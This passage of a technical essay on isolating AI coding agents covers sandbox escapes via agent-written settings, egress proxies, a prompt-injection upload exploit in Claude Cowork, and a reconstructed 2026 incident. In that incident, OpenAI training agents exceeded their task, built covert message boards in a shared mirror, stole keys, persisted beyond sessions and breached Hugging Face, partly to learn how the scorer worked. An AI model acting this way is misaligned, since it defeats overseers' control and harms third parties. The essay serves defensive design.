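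*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar, reports seven findings in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of them, the agent wrote a file inside the project, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) adds version numbers and vendors' responses.

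| Product | What failed | Missing control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had changed | Run helper programs under the agent's restrictions | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Its Git extension acted on Git settings that the agent had written | Protect Git settings whatever their folder is called | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | It ran hook commands from the project's settings | Stop the agent from writing hook settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
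| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had defined | Require approval for new tasks | No fix listed |
| Codex | It approved a "safe" command by name alone | Check arguments and side effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach the Docker socket | Block the socket | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called the report informational; the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |
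| Antigravity | Its macOS sandbox allowed whatever it did not forbid | Forbid everything by default | No fix listed |

Google rated the two Antigravity findings as hard to exploit because the attacker has to deceive the user or get them to trust a poisoned repository. That is a real obstacle, but a single email overcame a similar one in Anthropic's exercise. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has an incentive to make the problem look large, but the vendors' fixes support most of its findings.

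Claude Code had a related problem with files from strangers. When a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let Claude Code act on the project's settings before the user had answered. Since those settings can define commands to run, opening a stranger's project could be enough to run the stranger's code.

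In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe finding what appear to be the same three flaws. In their account, the first took effect only after the user accepted the prompt, but the prompt didn't make clear that commands would run. The second let helper programs start before the user answered, and the third could send the user's Anthropic key to an address set by the project. Anthropic made the warning clearer and now holds back helper programs and network requests until the user accepts. Its general advice is not to read a project's settings before then.

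A trust prompt does little to protect against settings that the agent itself writes, because the user has already trusted the folder by then. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval for such changes. NVIDIA would forbid the agent from making them even with approval, so a person would have to edit the file directly. NVIDIA's rule seems better, because Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt.

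Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings, Git hooks, editor settings and shell start-up files in the project folder, so Git can't switch branches if it has to replace one of those files. On Linux, the standalone version of the sandbox builds its list of protected files at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review such files after an unattended run.

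No such list is likely to be complete. Miner points out that Cursor's hook flaw involved a settings file named after Claude, because Cursor had adopted another product's format. The agent also has to be able to edit build files and tests, which are programs. The safeguard is to run them only in a sandbox until someone has reviewed them, which is easiest if the agent works on a private copy.

### State that outlives a session

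A malicious instruction can outlast the sandbox if the agent saves it where a later session will read it. Anthropic lists several such places, including the product's memory, the `CLAUDE.md` instruction file, mounted workspaces and the folders where scheduled agents keep their state. Suppose a poisoned README leads the test-repair agent to record in its instruction file that the tests need an extra package. The agent would probably treat this as the operator's advice in every later run that loads the file.

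After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's researchers posted the working prompt in the company's Slack. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the researchers added a distinctive string to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked up the text.

Docker's sandboxes can share a folder of skills, which are instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks. Docker warns that a sandbox with write access can change the skills that agents in other sandboxes use, even if those sandboxes have only read access. Its documentation gives the default as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so it is safer to set the mode explicitly.

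The simplest fix is to mount instruction files and skills read-only and have a person review every change. NVIDIA also recommends either deleting the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it regularly, for example once a week, though a weekly rebuild could leave a planted file in use for days. The test-repair job needs no memory of earlier runs, so the orchestrator can delete its sandbox after each one. For agents that do need memory, Anthropic expects classifiers will increasingly check it at start-up, though classifiers miss some attacks.

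### Mounts and patch review for the test-repair job

The test-repair sandbox needs only these folders:

| Folder | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| System folders | Base image with Python, Git and a compiler | Read-only, under a temporary writable layer |
| `/source` | The project's tracked files and Git history | Read-only |
| `/work` | The agent's private copy | Read-write |
| `/tmp` | Temporary files | Read-write |

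The operator does not mount home directories, keys, the container socket or files from other jobs in the sandbox. The agent's instructions stay outside the sandbox with the harness. If the sandbox is a Firecracker microVM, the host can supply the base image and `/source` as read-only virtual disks. The agent can't make these disks writable, even as administrator of the guest.

The patch is the only thing that comes back, and it goes through four steps:

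1. The harness has Git print the agent's changes inside the sandbox and saves the output as plain text. It doesn't run Git on the agent's folder from outside, because Git might then act on settings that the agent had changed. The agent could tamper with the output, but the reviewers will read and apply exactly this text.
2. A checking program reads the patch without running any of it. It rejects links, binary files and changes to Git, editor or agent settings. It flags changes to build files and dependencies, because a new dependency takes up one line but can bring in thousands of lines that nobody has reviewed.
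3. The orchestrator applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a new sandbox and runs the tests there. This confirms that the repair doesn't depend on something left over from the agent's session.
4. A developer reads the patch. Only if the developer approves it does the service push it to the shared repository, where automated builds may run it with access to credentials.

For example, if the agent fixed three lines of a date parser and added an editor task, the second step would reject the patch before anyone opened it in an editor.

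Docker's clone mode returns the agent's work in a similar way. The developer fetches the commits as if from a stranger's repository, and nothing enters the project until the developer merges them. If the agent instead works in a folder mounted read-write, the developer has to inspect the Git hooks separately, because Git's list of changes doesn't include them.

A second model could help with the review, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) planted 11 backdoors in a program of about 500 lines and had a small model look for them. It found 6 in ordinary code, and 10 when the code followed strict conventions and the model had a tool for looking up documentation. With an earlier version of the prompt, the model did slightly worse on the strict code than on the ordinary code. For now, a model's warnings are a reason to read the flagged part of a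 patch more carefully, but its approval shouldn't replace the developer's.

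## Limits on network access

The test-repair agent and the tests and packages it runs must be able to read the project's source code, so file rules can't keep the source from leaking, but network rules can. Network rules also determine which outside programs and instructions can reach the agent, and which of the operator's own services its code could attack.

### Refusal by default

The usual advice is to start with no network access and then add the destinations the job needs. An operator who starts with open access has to list the dangerous destinations instead, and nobody can list every site that accepts uploads. Older Docker documentation describes a default that allowed all traffic except to blocked ranges such as private networks. Docker now blocks any destination that no rule allows.

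Many products block network access except to destinations on a ready-made list. GitHub puts its Copilot coding agent behind a firewall by default, with a recommended allowlist for downloading packages. The University of Cambridge suggests that its developers start with a profile that permits common development services, then widen it for each project in a small file kept beside the code.

Another option is to split the run into two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex installs the specified packages with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user enables access. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* also recommends removing access to package registries before generated code runs. This works well if the project's list of dependencies is complete. If a package turns out to be missing, the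 agent can't install it while offline, and someone has to repeat the setup.

Whichever approach the operator chooses, an empty allowlist must block every destination. This is worth testing, because a programmer can easily write a filter that allows all traffic when the list is empty.

### One permitted request

Suppose the test-repair agent finds that a package is missing and starts the installer. The installer can't connect directly to the operator's package mirror, `packages.internal`, because the sandbox's only route leads to the egress proxy. Claude Code creates this route with a socket file that connects to a proxy outside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the microVM has no network card, and its traffic goes over a direct channel to a proxy on the host.

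The request then goes through these steps:

1. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to `packages.internal` on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
2. The proxy looks for that name and port on the allowlist. If they aren't there, it refuses.
3. The proxy looks up the name's numeric address and compares it with a list of forbidden ranges, such as private networks and cloud metadata addresses. Otherwise the owner of an approved name could point it at one of the operator's internal machines. The mirror is itself on a private network, so the operator has to make an exception for its exact address.
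4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked. It doesn't look the name up again, because the second answer might differ from the first.
5. The installer starts an encrypted session. Its first message normally contains the site's name in plain text, and the proxy checks that this matches the name in step 1.
6. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it also checks what the request does. It could permit a download and refuse an upload.
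7. The proxy forwards the request, returns the package, and logs the run, the destination, the decision and the amount of data.

Most of these checks come from *Tracekit Box*, in which a separate program also has to approve and sign each connection before the proxy opens it. By default, a connection to a host that isn't on the list waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it, and the proxy caps such requests at 30 a minute. An unattended service should refuse these connections instead. Even with a person present, the approval rates for Claude Code suggest that people would approve most requests.

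*Tracekit Box* passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, in which a sandbox installed a Python package through the proxy, failed to reach an unlisted site, and got an error when it tried a cloud metadata address. The system's developer ran these scripted checks, and nobody had yet tested the sandbox with a capable agent instructed to escape.

### Name lookups

Programs find a site's address through DNS, the internet's directory of names. An unrestricted DNS service gives code in a sandbox a two-way connection to the internet, even if everything else is blocked. When the service has no stored answer for a name, it forwards the lookup to a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner receives the text of the name, which the code chose, and sends back an answer. Operators can easily leave lookups open because they seem harmless. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time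 after saying its AI agents escaped* that in September 2026, a month after announcing tighter network rules, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models because an agent had reached the internet through a gap in the company's DNS controls.

*Tracekit Box* gives the sandbox no DNS. The host looks up permitted names, and looks up an unlisted name only after someone has approved the connection. Docker instead gives each sandbox an internal lookup service that applies the same network policy as the proxy.

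Having no DNS is simpler, but it breaks programs that ignore the proxy and look up names themselves. The sandbox in *Tracekit Box* supports only ordinary web traffic, so a test that contacts a time server or logs in to another machine would fail. That is acceptable for the test-repair job, since a test suite that depends on such services is unreliable anyway.

### What each kind of filter can read

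A filter can examine the numeric address, the host name or the decrypted request.

| Filter | What it can read | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Address, port and protocol | Which of several sites at one address the code is using | Little processing, but someone has to keep the addresses current |
| Host name | Name and port of the site, amount of data | The account, the function and the data | Traffic that doesn't name its site needs a separate rule |
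| Decrypted content | The whole request and the reply | Data disguised as part of a normal request | Some programs stop working, and the proxy handles secrets in plain text |

Address rules work well for blocking whole private networks, and they apply to every program and protocol. But a modern web service's addresses may change, so address rules are a poor way to allow access to one. Vercel therefore recommends combining them with domain rules.

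Host-name filtering is common in coding agents. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in proxy filters connections by the requested host name and doesn't decrypt the traffic. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation warned that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` could let data out. It also warned about domain fronting, in which the unencrypted part of a connection names an approved site and the encrypted request inside names a different one.

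*Tracekit Box* lists domain fronting among the weaknesses it closes, but this claim seems too strong. The check in step 5 compares two names that the proxy can read. The proxy can read the name inside the encrypted request only if it decrypts the request, and by default it decrypts traffic only to hosts for which it holds a credential.

To decrypt traffic, the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the site's, and the operator configures the sandbox to trust it. *Tracekit Box* can do this for every permitted site, but programs that accept only a particular certificate then stop working. A proxy that reads and rewrites requests is also a complicated program. The developer of *Tracekit Box* tested the system with large numbers of malformed inputs and found nine flaws, six in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site. The developer fixed all nine,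 but the flaws support Anthropic's view that custom-built components are often the weakest.

### The approved-domain case

Anthropic reached that view partly because an outside party reported a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models, because it needs that address to work.

In the reported case, the folder the user had shared with Cowork contained a malicious file. The file held hidden instructions and an API key (a password for programs) for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file-storage function. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

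The virtual machine's isolation worked, and the allowlist applied its rule correctly, but nothing checked whose account the request used. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a capability grant, meaning that the entry permits every function reachable at that address. The entry that let Cowork send queries to the model also let it upload files to any Anthropic account.

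The fix is a new proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's interface and checks the key in each request, which it can do reliably. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session and rejects any other key, including one planted in a file. It also blocks the headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere on the caller's behalf. A rule that permits only downloads would not have solved the problem, because a query to the model also has to send data.

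Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. But an agent that became administrator of the virtual machine could probably tamper with the check, and the destination filter would still allow the address. A proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, would be harder to tamper with and could also identify which machine sent the request. *Tracekit Box* handles credentials this way.

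The same problem can arise with any approved host that accepts uploads or fetches material for its callers. For example, *Tracekit Box*'s ready-made allowlist for the Go programming language includes a public service that fetches packages from hosts the caller names. An agent could use that service to pass project data to a host that isn't on the list. The developer can prevent this only by shortening the allowlist.

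### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

Most programs use a proxy only because they are configured to, and any program can ignore that configuration. As with resource limits, the host has to enforce the restriction by blocking every network route out of the sandbox except the proxy.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the rules for the next run either. Cambridge keeps extra domains in a file beside the code, which makes them easy to review, but an agent with write access to the project might add its own. *Tracekit Box* won't apply an agent's change to its settings file without explicit consent. In the test-repair job, the program that checks the patch should reject such changes, as it does changes to editor and agent settings.

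In a cloud data centre, the network boundary is defined by settings that anyone with the right credentials can change. During the July 2026 intrusion, agents with stolen credentials created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers. This may have opened part of OpenAI's infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new routes out. In the test-repair service, therefore, neither the sandbox nor the proxy should hold a credential that can alter the network.

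### OpenAI's new rules

During the intrusion, OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet directly, but it later got out through the package mirror. OpenAI's new rules therefore also cover transitive access, meaning access through another system that can reach the internet. Technical controls block both direct and transitive access for high-risk or untrusted workloads. The one exception is a service that supplies cached web content, which these workloads may use only if a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may use the service, in some cases to fetch live pages, only after a case-by-case decision.

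OpenAI enforces the restrictions for high-risk work in two independent layers, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, the group of machines that the sandboxes run on. If an agent takes over its host and removes the sandbox's rules, the cluster's firewall should still block the traffic. The second layer only helps if it is independent of the first. If two firewalls load their rules from the same file, for example, one bad edit could open both.

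Even approved connections are checked for intrusions, leaks and unusual volumes of data. These checks partly address the problem in the Cowork case, where a legitimate destination was misused.

### A published configuration

Winninger's paper on coding agents includes the full network configuration of a sandbox for one developer's laptop. The agent runs in a virtual machine, or in a container if it needs the graphics processor. Both send their traffic through the same proxy, which accepts only requests for encrypted connections on port 443 to hosts on its list. The list covers package sources for Arch Linux and Python, as well as PyTorch, Hugging Face, GitHub and a few model providers.

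Three sets of firewall rules on the host make the proxy unavoidable:

- A permanent set blocks the agent's user account from private networks, including the developer's own virtual private network.
- During a container session, a second set lets that account connect only to the proxy.
- For the virtual machine, a third set permits only connections to the proxy, the exchange that assigns the machine an address, and simple diagnostic messages. The host forwards nothing else.

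Winninger switches off the firewall inside the virtual machine because the host does all the filtering. Neither kind of sandbox can send its own DNS queries, so the proxy has to look up domain names.

The proxy's address falls within one of the private ranges that the permanent rules block, and in the Linux firewall a refusal in one set of rules overrides permission in another. A start-up script therefore adds a narrow exception for the proxy, and another script removes it at the end. The test-repair service would have the same problem if its proxy or mirror had a private address.

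The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, which keeps it simple and prevents it from seeing the contents of requests, but also prevents it from limiting what the agent does at an approved site. Approved sites include GitHub and Hugging Face, which both accept uploads, and model providers whose interfaces may store files. The proxy would have let through the upload in the Cowork case. A separate proxy reads the messages between the agent and the model and could also check the key, but for now it only looks for prompt injection.

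Winninger calls the system a prototype and would now replace its network layer with OpenShell, an agent sandbox that NVIDIA released in March 2026. OpenShell can restrict individual operations and paths at an approved site. It has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so the sandbox must trust a temporary certificate authority.

### The allowlist for the test-repair job

The test-repair job needs a single entry on its allowlist, the package mirror. The rules on each layer would be these:

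| Layer | Permits | Response to anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | Connections from the sandbox to the egress proxy | Drop it, including DNS and traffic to other sandboxes |
| Egress proxy | Read requests to `packages.internal`, port 443, for the package index and package files | Refuse it, give the reason and log it |
| Cluster firewall | Connections from the proxy to the mirror's address, port 443 | Drop it and alert the operator |

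The alert belongs on the cluster firewall because the proxy should never attempt any other connection for this job. If it does, someone has misconfigured it or broken into it. The cluster firewall should have its own copy of the rule, which the proxy's administrator account can't change.

GitHub and the model provider aren't on the list, because the orchestrator and the harness contact them from outside the sandbox. An operator without a mirror could permit `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, the two hosts in the Python preset of *Tracekit Box*, but the agent would then have a direct connection to the public internet.

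The restriction to read requests follows OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which lets users limit an agent to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. A package installer does not need OPTIONS, which is only used to find out what a server supports. The proxy has to decrypt the connection to enforce the restriction. It can use a certificate authority that is valid only for the mirror, much as *Tracekit Box* does for the hosts it decrypts.

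Read requests can still carry data out, because the code can put data in the address it requests. With an internal package mirror, that data should get no further than the mirror's logs, provided the mirror doesn't forward requests for unknown packages to a public registry.

### Broad defaults and lists that are too strict

Ready-made lists are often much broader than this. The "common dependencies" setting in AWS's Kiro agent permits the whole of `amazonaws.com`, a domain under which Amazon's cloud customers store files, so an attacker could rent storage there. Kiro also has a stricter setting that permits little more than work with GitHub. Docker warns that its default list includes wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which cover many services besides AI, and advises users to remove entries they don't need. Vendors probably choose broad lists because a new user whose first installation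 fails may give up on the sandbox.

A list that is too strict also causes problems. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and, among other things, tried and failed to reach the internet through the package mirror. The block was still right, but OpenAI could have avoided this by putting the files in the sandbox beforehand.

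In the test-repair job, a strict allowlist could cause a test that downloads sample data to fail. The agent might then try to fix code that already works, or delete the test. An error message that explains the block helps the agent recognise that the network restriction caused the failure. The developer also needs to know, so GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (the agent's proposed change) when the firewall has blocked something.

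An operator can also run the service on a sample of projects and check the proxy's log for refused requests before settling on the list. If many projects need the same time-zone file, for example, adding the file to the base image is safer than permitting the site that hosts it.

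## What remains after a sandbox is deleted: the intrusion of July 2026

When the test-repair job ends, the orchestrator deletes its sandbox. The kernel ends the job's processes and frees their memory. The deletion also removes the agent's private copy of the project, the temporary folder and the writable layer over the system folders. In a microVM, it removes the guest kernel too, so an agent that had gained administrator rights there loses them.

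The orchestrator deletes only what it created for the run. Anything that the agent's code changed or copied elsewhere can remain:

- **Valid credentials.** A token is a short piece of text. A copy saved outside the sandbox works until it expires or the service that issued it revokes it.
- **New accounts.** An account that the code created on a shared service stays on that service's list of users.
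- **Files in shared stores.** A file uploaded to a package mirror stays there until someone deletes it, and later runs may read it.
- **Altered images.** If the code replaced an image that sandboxes start from, every new sandbox starts with the change.
- **Queued jobs.** A job that the code submitted starts when its turn comes, even if the run that submitted it has ended.
- **Compromised hosts.** Code that has escaped to the host keeps running there after the sandbox is gone.

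The 2026 intrusion that began in OpenAI's research environment produced examples of nearly all of these.

### One package mirror for separate runs

OpenAI hosted its own package mirror using Artifactory, a JFrog product. Each run had its own container, but many runs logged in to the mirror with the same credential, which let them write files as well as fetch packages. OpenAI dates the first file agents wrote there to 20 April 2026.

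On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the mirror asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. The shared credential already let them read and write there, so the boundary between runs had failed before any agent successfully exploited a flaw in the mirror. The missing control was a separate identity and storage area for each run.

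On 26 May, agents also got past the network boundary. They used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. It lists 11 June as the day OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model, which could use the messages that earlier models had left. This was apparently the unreleased research model that later drove most of the intrusion.

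### Administrator access, an outage and a rebuild

By late June, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

On 26 June, agents in this test used another flaw in the mirror to turn the shared credential into administrator access. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. They then installed extensions that let them run commands on the mirror. Deleting their sandboxes would not have removed the accounts or the extensions.

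OpenAI investigated a security alert on 27 June but let the test continue. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the mirror down, and responders found an unauthorised account and the extensions. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt mirror into service early on 6 July. New runs no longer received the shared credential. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not yet understand the board's importance.

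Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the mirror again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt version came online. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time using the names of folders in the mirror's cache.

Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that agents could write to this board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. Withdrawing the shared credential had closed one route to administrator access, but the runs still shared a cache that all of them could read and write.

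The rebuild also had no effect on what the model had learned in earlier runs, which was stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The research model had trained while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication in rare cases, and thinks this probably made using the mirror as a message board a more obvious idea.

### How runs passed work to each other

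According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation.

The board preserved the agents' work in two ways. When a container reset, the agent's memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. The board also let agents hand work to newcomers. About ten hours after the board appeared, an agent with the same task as its founder discovered it, and the founder gave the newcomer a file of its research so far. The newcomer later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

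Some agents set up automatic triggers that sent information to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The triggers presumably worked because the sandbox was still running after the agent's last action, so an operator should delete the sandbox promptly when the agent stops.

### From the mirror to Hugging Face

On 9 July, the day two agents took over the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes, agents also gained two bases outside OpenAI. One was a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. The other was a storage account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account's credentials had leaked. Deleting every sandbox OpenAI owned would not have affected either base.

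The agents then turned to Hugging Face, which they thought might hold material about their test. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials for the company's live systems. By 16:07 UTC, agents were running commands on a production worker, one of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users.

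The agents installed a control program on the workers. It collected its instructions from a public dataset and saved its results to the same dataset, so no agent had to keep a connection open, and a different run could read the results without contacting the workers. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public evidence, describes the workers as reusable infrastructure.

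In all, agents ran code on 41 production workers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters. They took full control of at least one production machine, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data, including a 731 MB file. Internal boundaries at Hugging Face had also failed. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere".

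Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. The company also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. The actions came from the agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used, according to a passage from the report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and it includes preparation because it starts two days before the agents got into the company's systems.

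A large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. By that morning, all the main coordinators they had identified had stopped too. Activity dropped, but the intrusion continued. On the evening of 11 July, agents had extracted a key to Hugging Face's private network. Nearly 27 hours later, the key still worked and the hijacked Modal application was still running. Agents used the key to connect the application to the network, and from there they copied source code.

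MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that whenever Hugging Face's defenders closed one path, the agents rebuilt their access by another. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

The companies and investigators give different motives for the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents could already produce the required answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

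### The key that a different run found

Agents also continued to attack OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. On 13 July, they broke into the rebuilt mirror and stole its signing key, which let them create administrator tokens that the mirror accepted. They left an encrypted copy of the key in part of the mirror's cache, along with the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens. Anyone in the environment could read that part of the cache without logging in.

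On 19 July, agents in a different run, powered by a different model, found this material. They decrypted the key, made a new administrator token and regained control of the mirror. They did not need any process, account or token from the earlier run, because anyone with a copy of the key could create new credentials as long as the mirror trusted it.

Deleting every sandbox between 13 and 19 July would therefore not have prevented this. OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key, but it did not yet know that agents had stolen the key.

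The same day, agents broke out of the mirror's container onto the machine that ran it, gained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. They also created the load balancers that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' storage account at Organization 1, where it found Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported them on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The credentials helped the two companies establish that they were investigating the same intrusion, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

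### What outlasted the runs

The table brings together the main things that could outlast a run, including some that played no known part in the Hugging Face breach.

| Date in 2026 | What persisted | Location | Why ending the run did not remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Notes between agents | Files in the package mirror | The mirror's storage was separate from the sandboxes |
| 26 June | Two administrator accounts | The mirror's list of users | The accounts did not depend on the run that created them |
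| 8 July | A new message board | The rebuilt mirror's cache | All runs used the same cache |
| 9 July | Access tokens valid for one year | Wherever an agent saved a copy | A token works until it expires or the issuer revokes it |
| 9 July | An altered test image | The mirror's image cache | The mirror could supply it to later runs |
| 9 July | Two outside bases | A Modal customer's application and an account at Organization 1 | OpenAI's orchestrator did not control them |
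| 10–11 July | Hugging Face credentials | The message board | They worked until someone revoked them |
| 11 July | A control program | Hugging Face's production workers | It ran on another company's machines |
| 13 July | The mirror's signing key and code for using it | A publicly readable part of the mirror's cache | The mirror still trusted the key |
| 19 July | Control of a host and a cluster | OpenAI's cloud systems | The access lay outside the agents' sandboxes |

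Some of what remained did little or no harm. The one-year tokens gave only anonymous access, and agents later tried and failed to obtain administrator rights. The altered image had the same name as a trusted one, so any later run that requested the trusted image could have received the altered one. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that another run downloaded or started the altered image.

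The closest thing to a queued job was at Hugging Face, where agents used a stolen key on 13 July to propose a change to a private code repository. The proposal made the company's automated build system run a job for them, and that job didn't need the agent's sandbox. The proposed change was a draft and never became part of the product.

By 20 July, the part of the mirror's cache that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of files. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of those 1.2 million, and one of its researchers worked with them to examine the rest. They estimated that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use of the mirror. Most of the remainder seemed to come from attempts to cheat on the cybersecurity tasks.

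### A failure of alignment or of ordinary security

OpenAI blames both its own precautions and the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matched what the company intended. It says the models cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also admits that it ran the test without its production safeguards, that its sandbox had weaknesses, and that staff failed to escalate early warnings. It calls the combination of events rare and unexpected.

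Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a "classic security isolation/segregation failure". OpenAI put the agents in separate containers but let all of them reach a mirror that had internet access. Many also shared a login, so the mirror couldn't distinguish one run from another. Designers of other sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that hostile code will eventually break out, so they add further barriers. Horatau thinks that OpenAI didn't make that assumption, and that most of what it presents as the models' capability also depended on the weak environment.

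The chronology strongly supports Horatau's account of how access persisted. The first message board required no exploit, and the key recovered on 19 July was in shared storage. He seems to be wrong about one detail, though. He blames the clean-up after the first compromise for leaving the key behind, but agents stole it a week later.

The design was more ordinary than the attackers. In early July, OpenAI did much of what a security team normally does. It revoked credentials, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service, and agents were back on the internet within two days. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist is not surprised that vulnerabilities can be combined, but is much more surprised by how good agents already are at finding long combinations.

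Poor separation also doesn't explain why the agents attacked another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly restricted agents to the specified vulnerability. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board quickly joined in. A few refused, although they could read the same messages and use the same mirror, so the models' behaviour was a separate cause.

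In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and just one of them found the 14 user credentials and shared them with the rest. If the same reduction had applied, about seven agents would still have taken part. Better behaviour makes an attack less likely, but runs would still need to be kept separate to stop one agent's discovery from reaching hundreds of others.

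OpenAI's description of the events as rare is less convincing, because agents had been leaving notes in the mirror since May. Several researchers also told the investigators that the models involved had a general tendency to create unauthorised message boards. In a personal essay, *the hugging face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

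The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others. Hugging Face and the outside investigators each examined the attack of 9–13 July. Hugging Face used logs that it had recovered itself. The investigators depended on messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and they relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes made mistakes. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or examine anything that happened after 13 July. OpenAI is the source for how a different run recovered the signing key, and it had little reason to invent such an embarrassing failure.

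## Package mirrors, caches and other services shared by sandboxes

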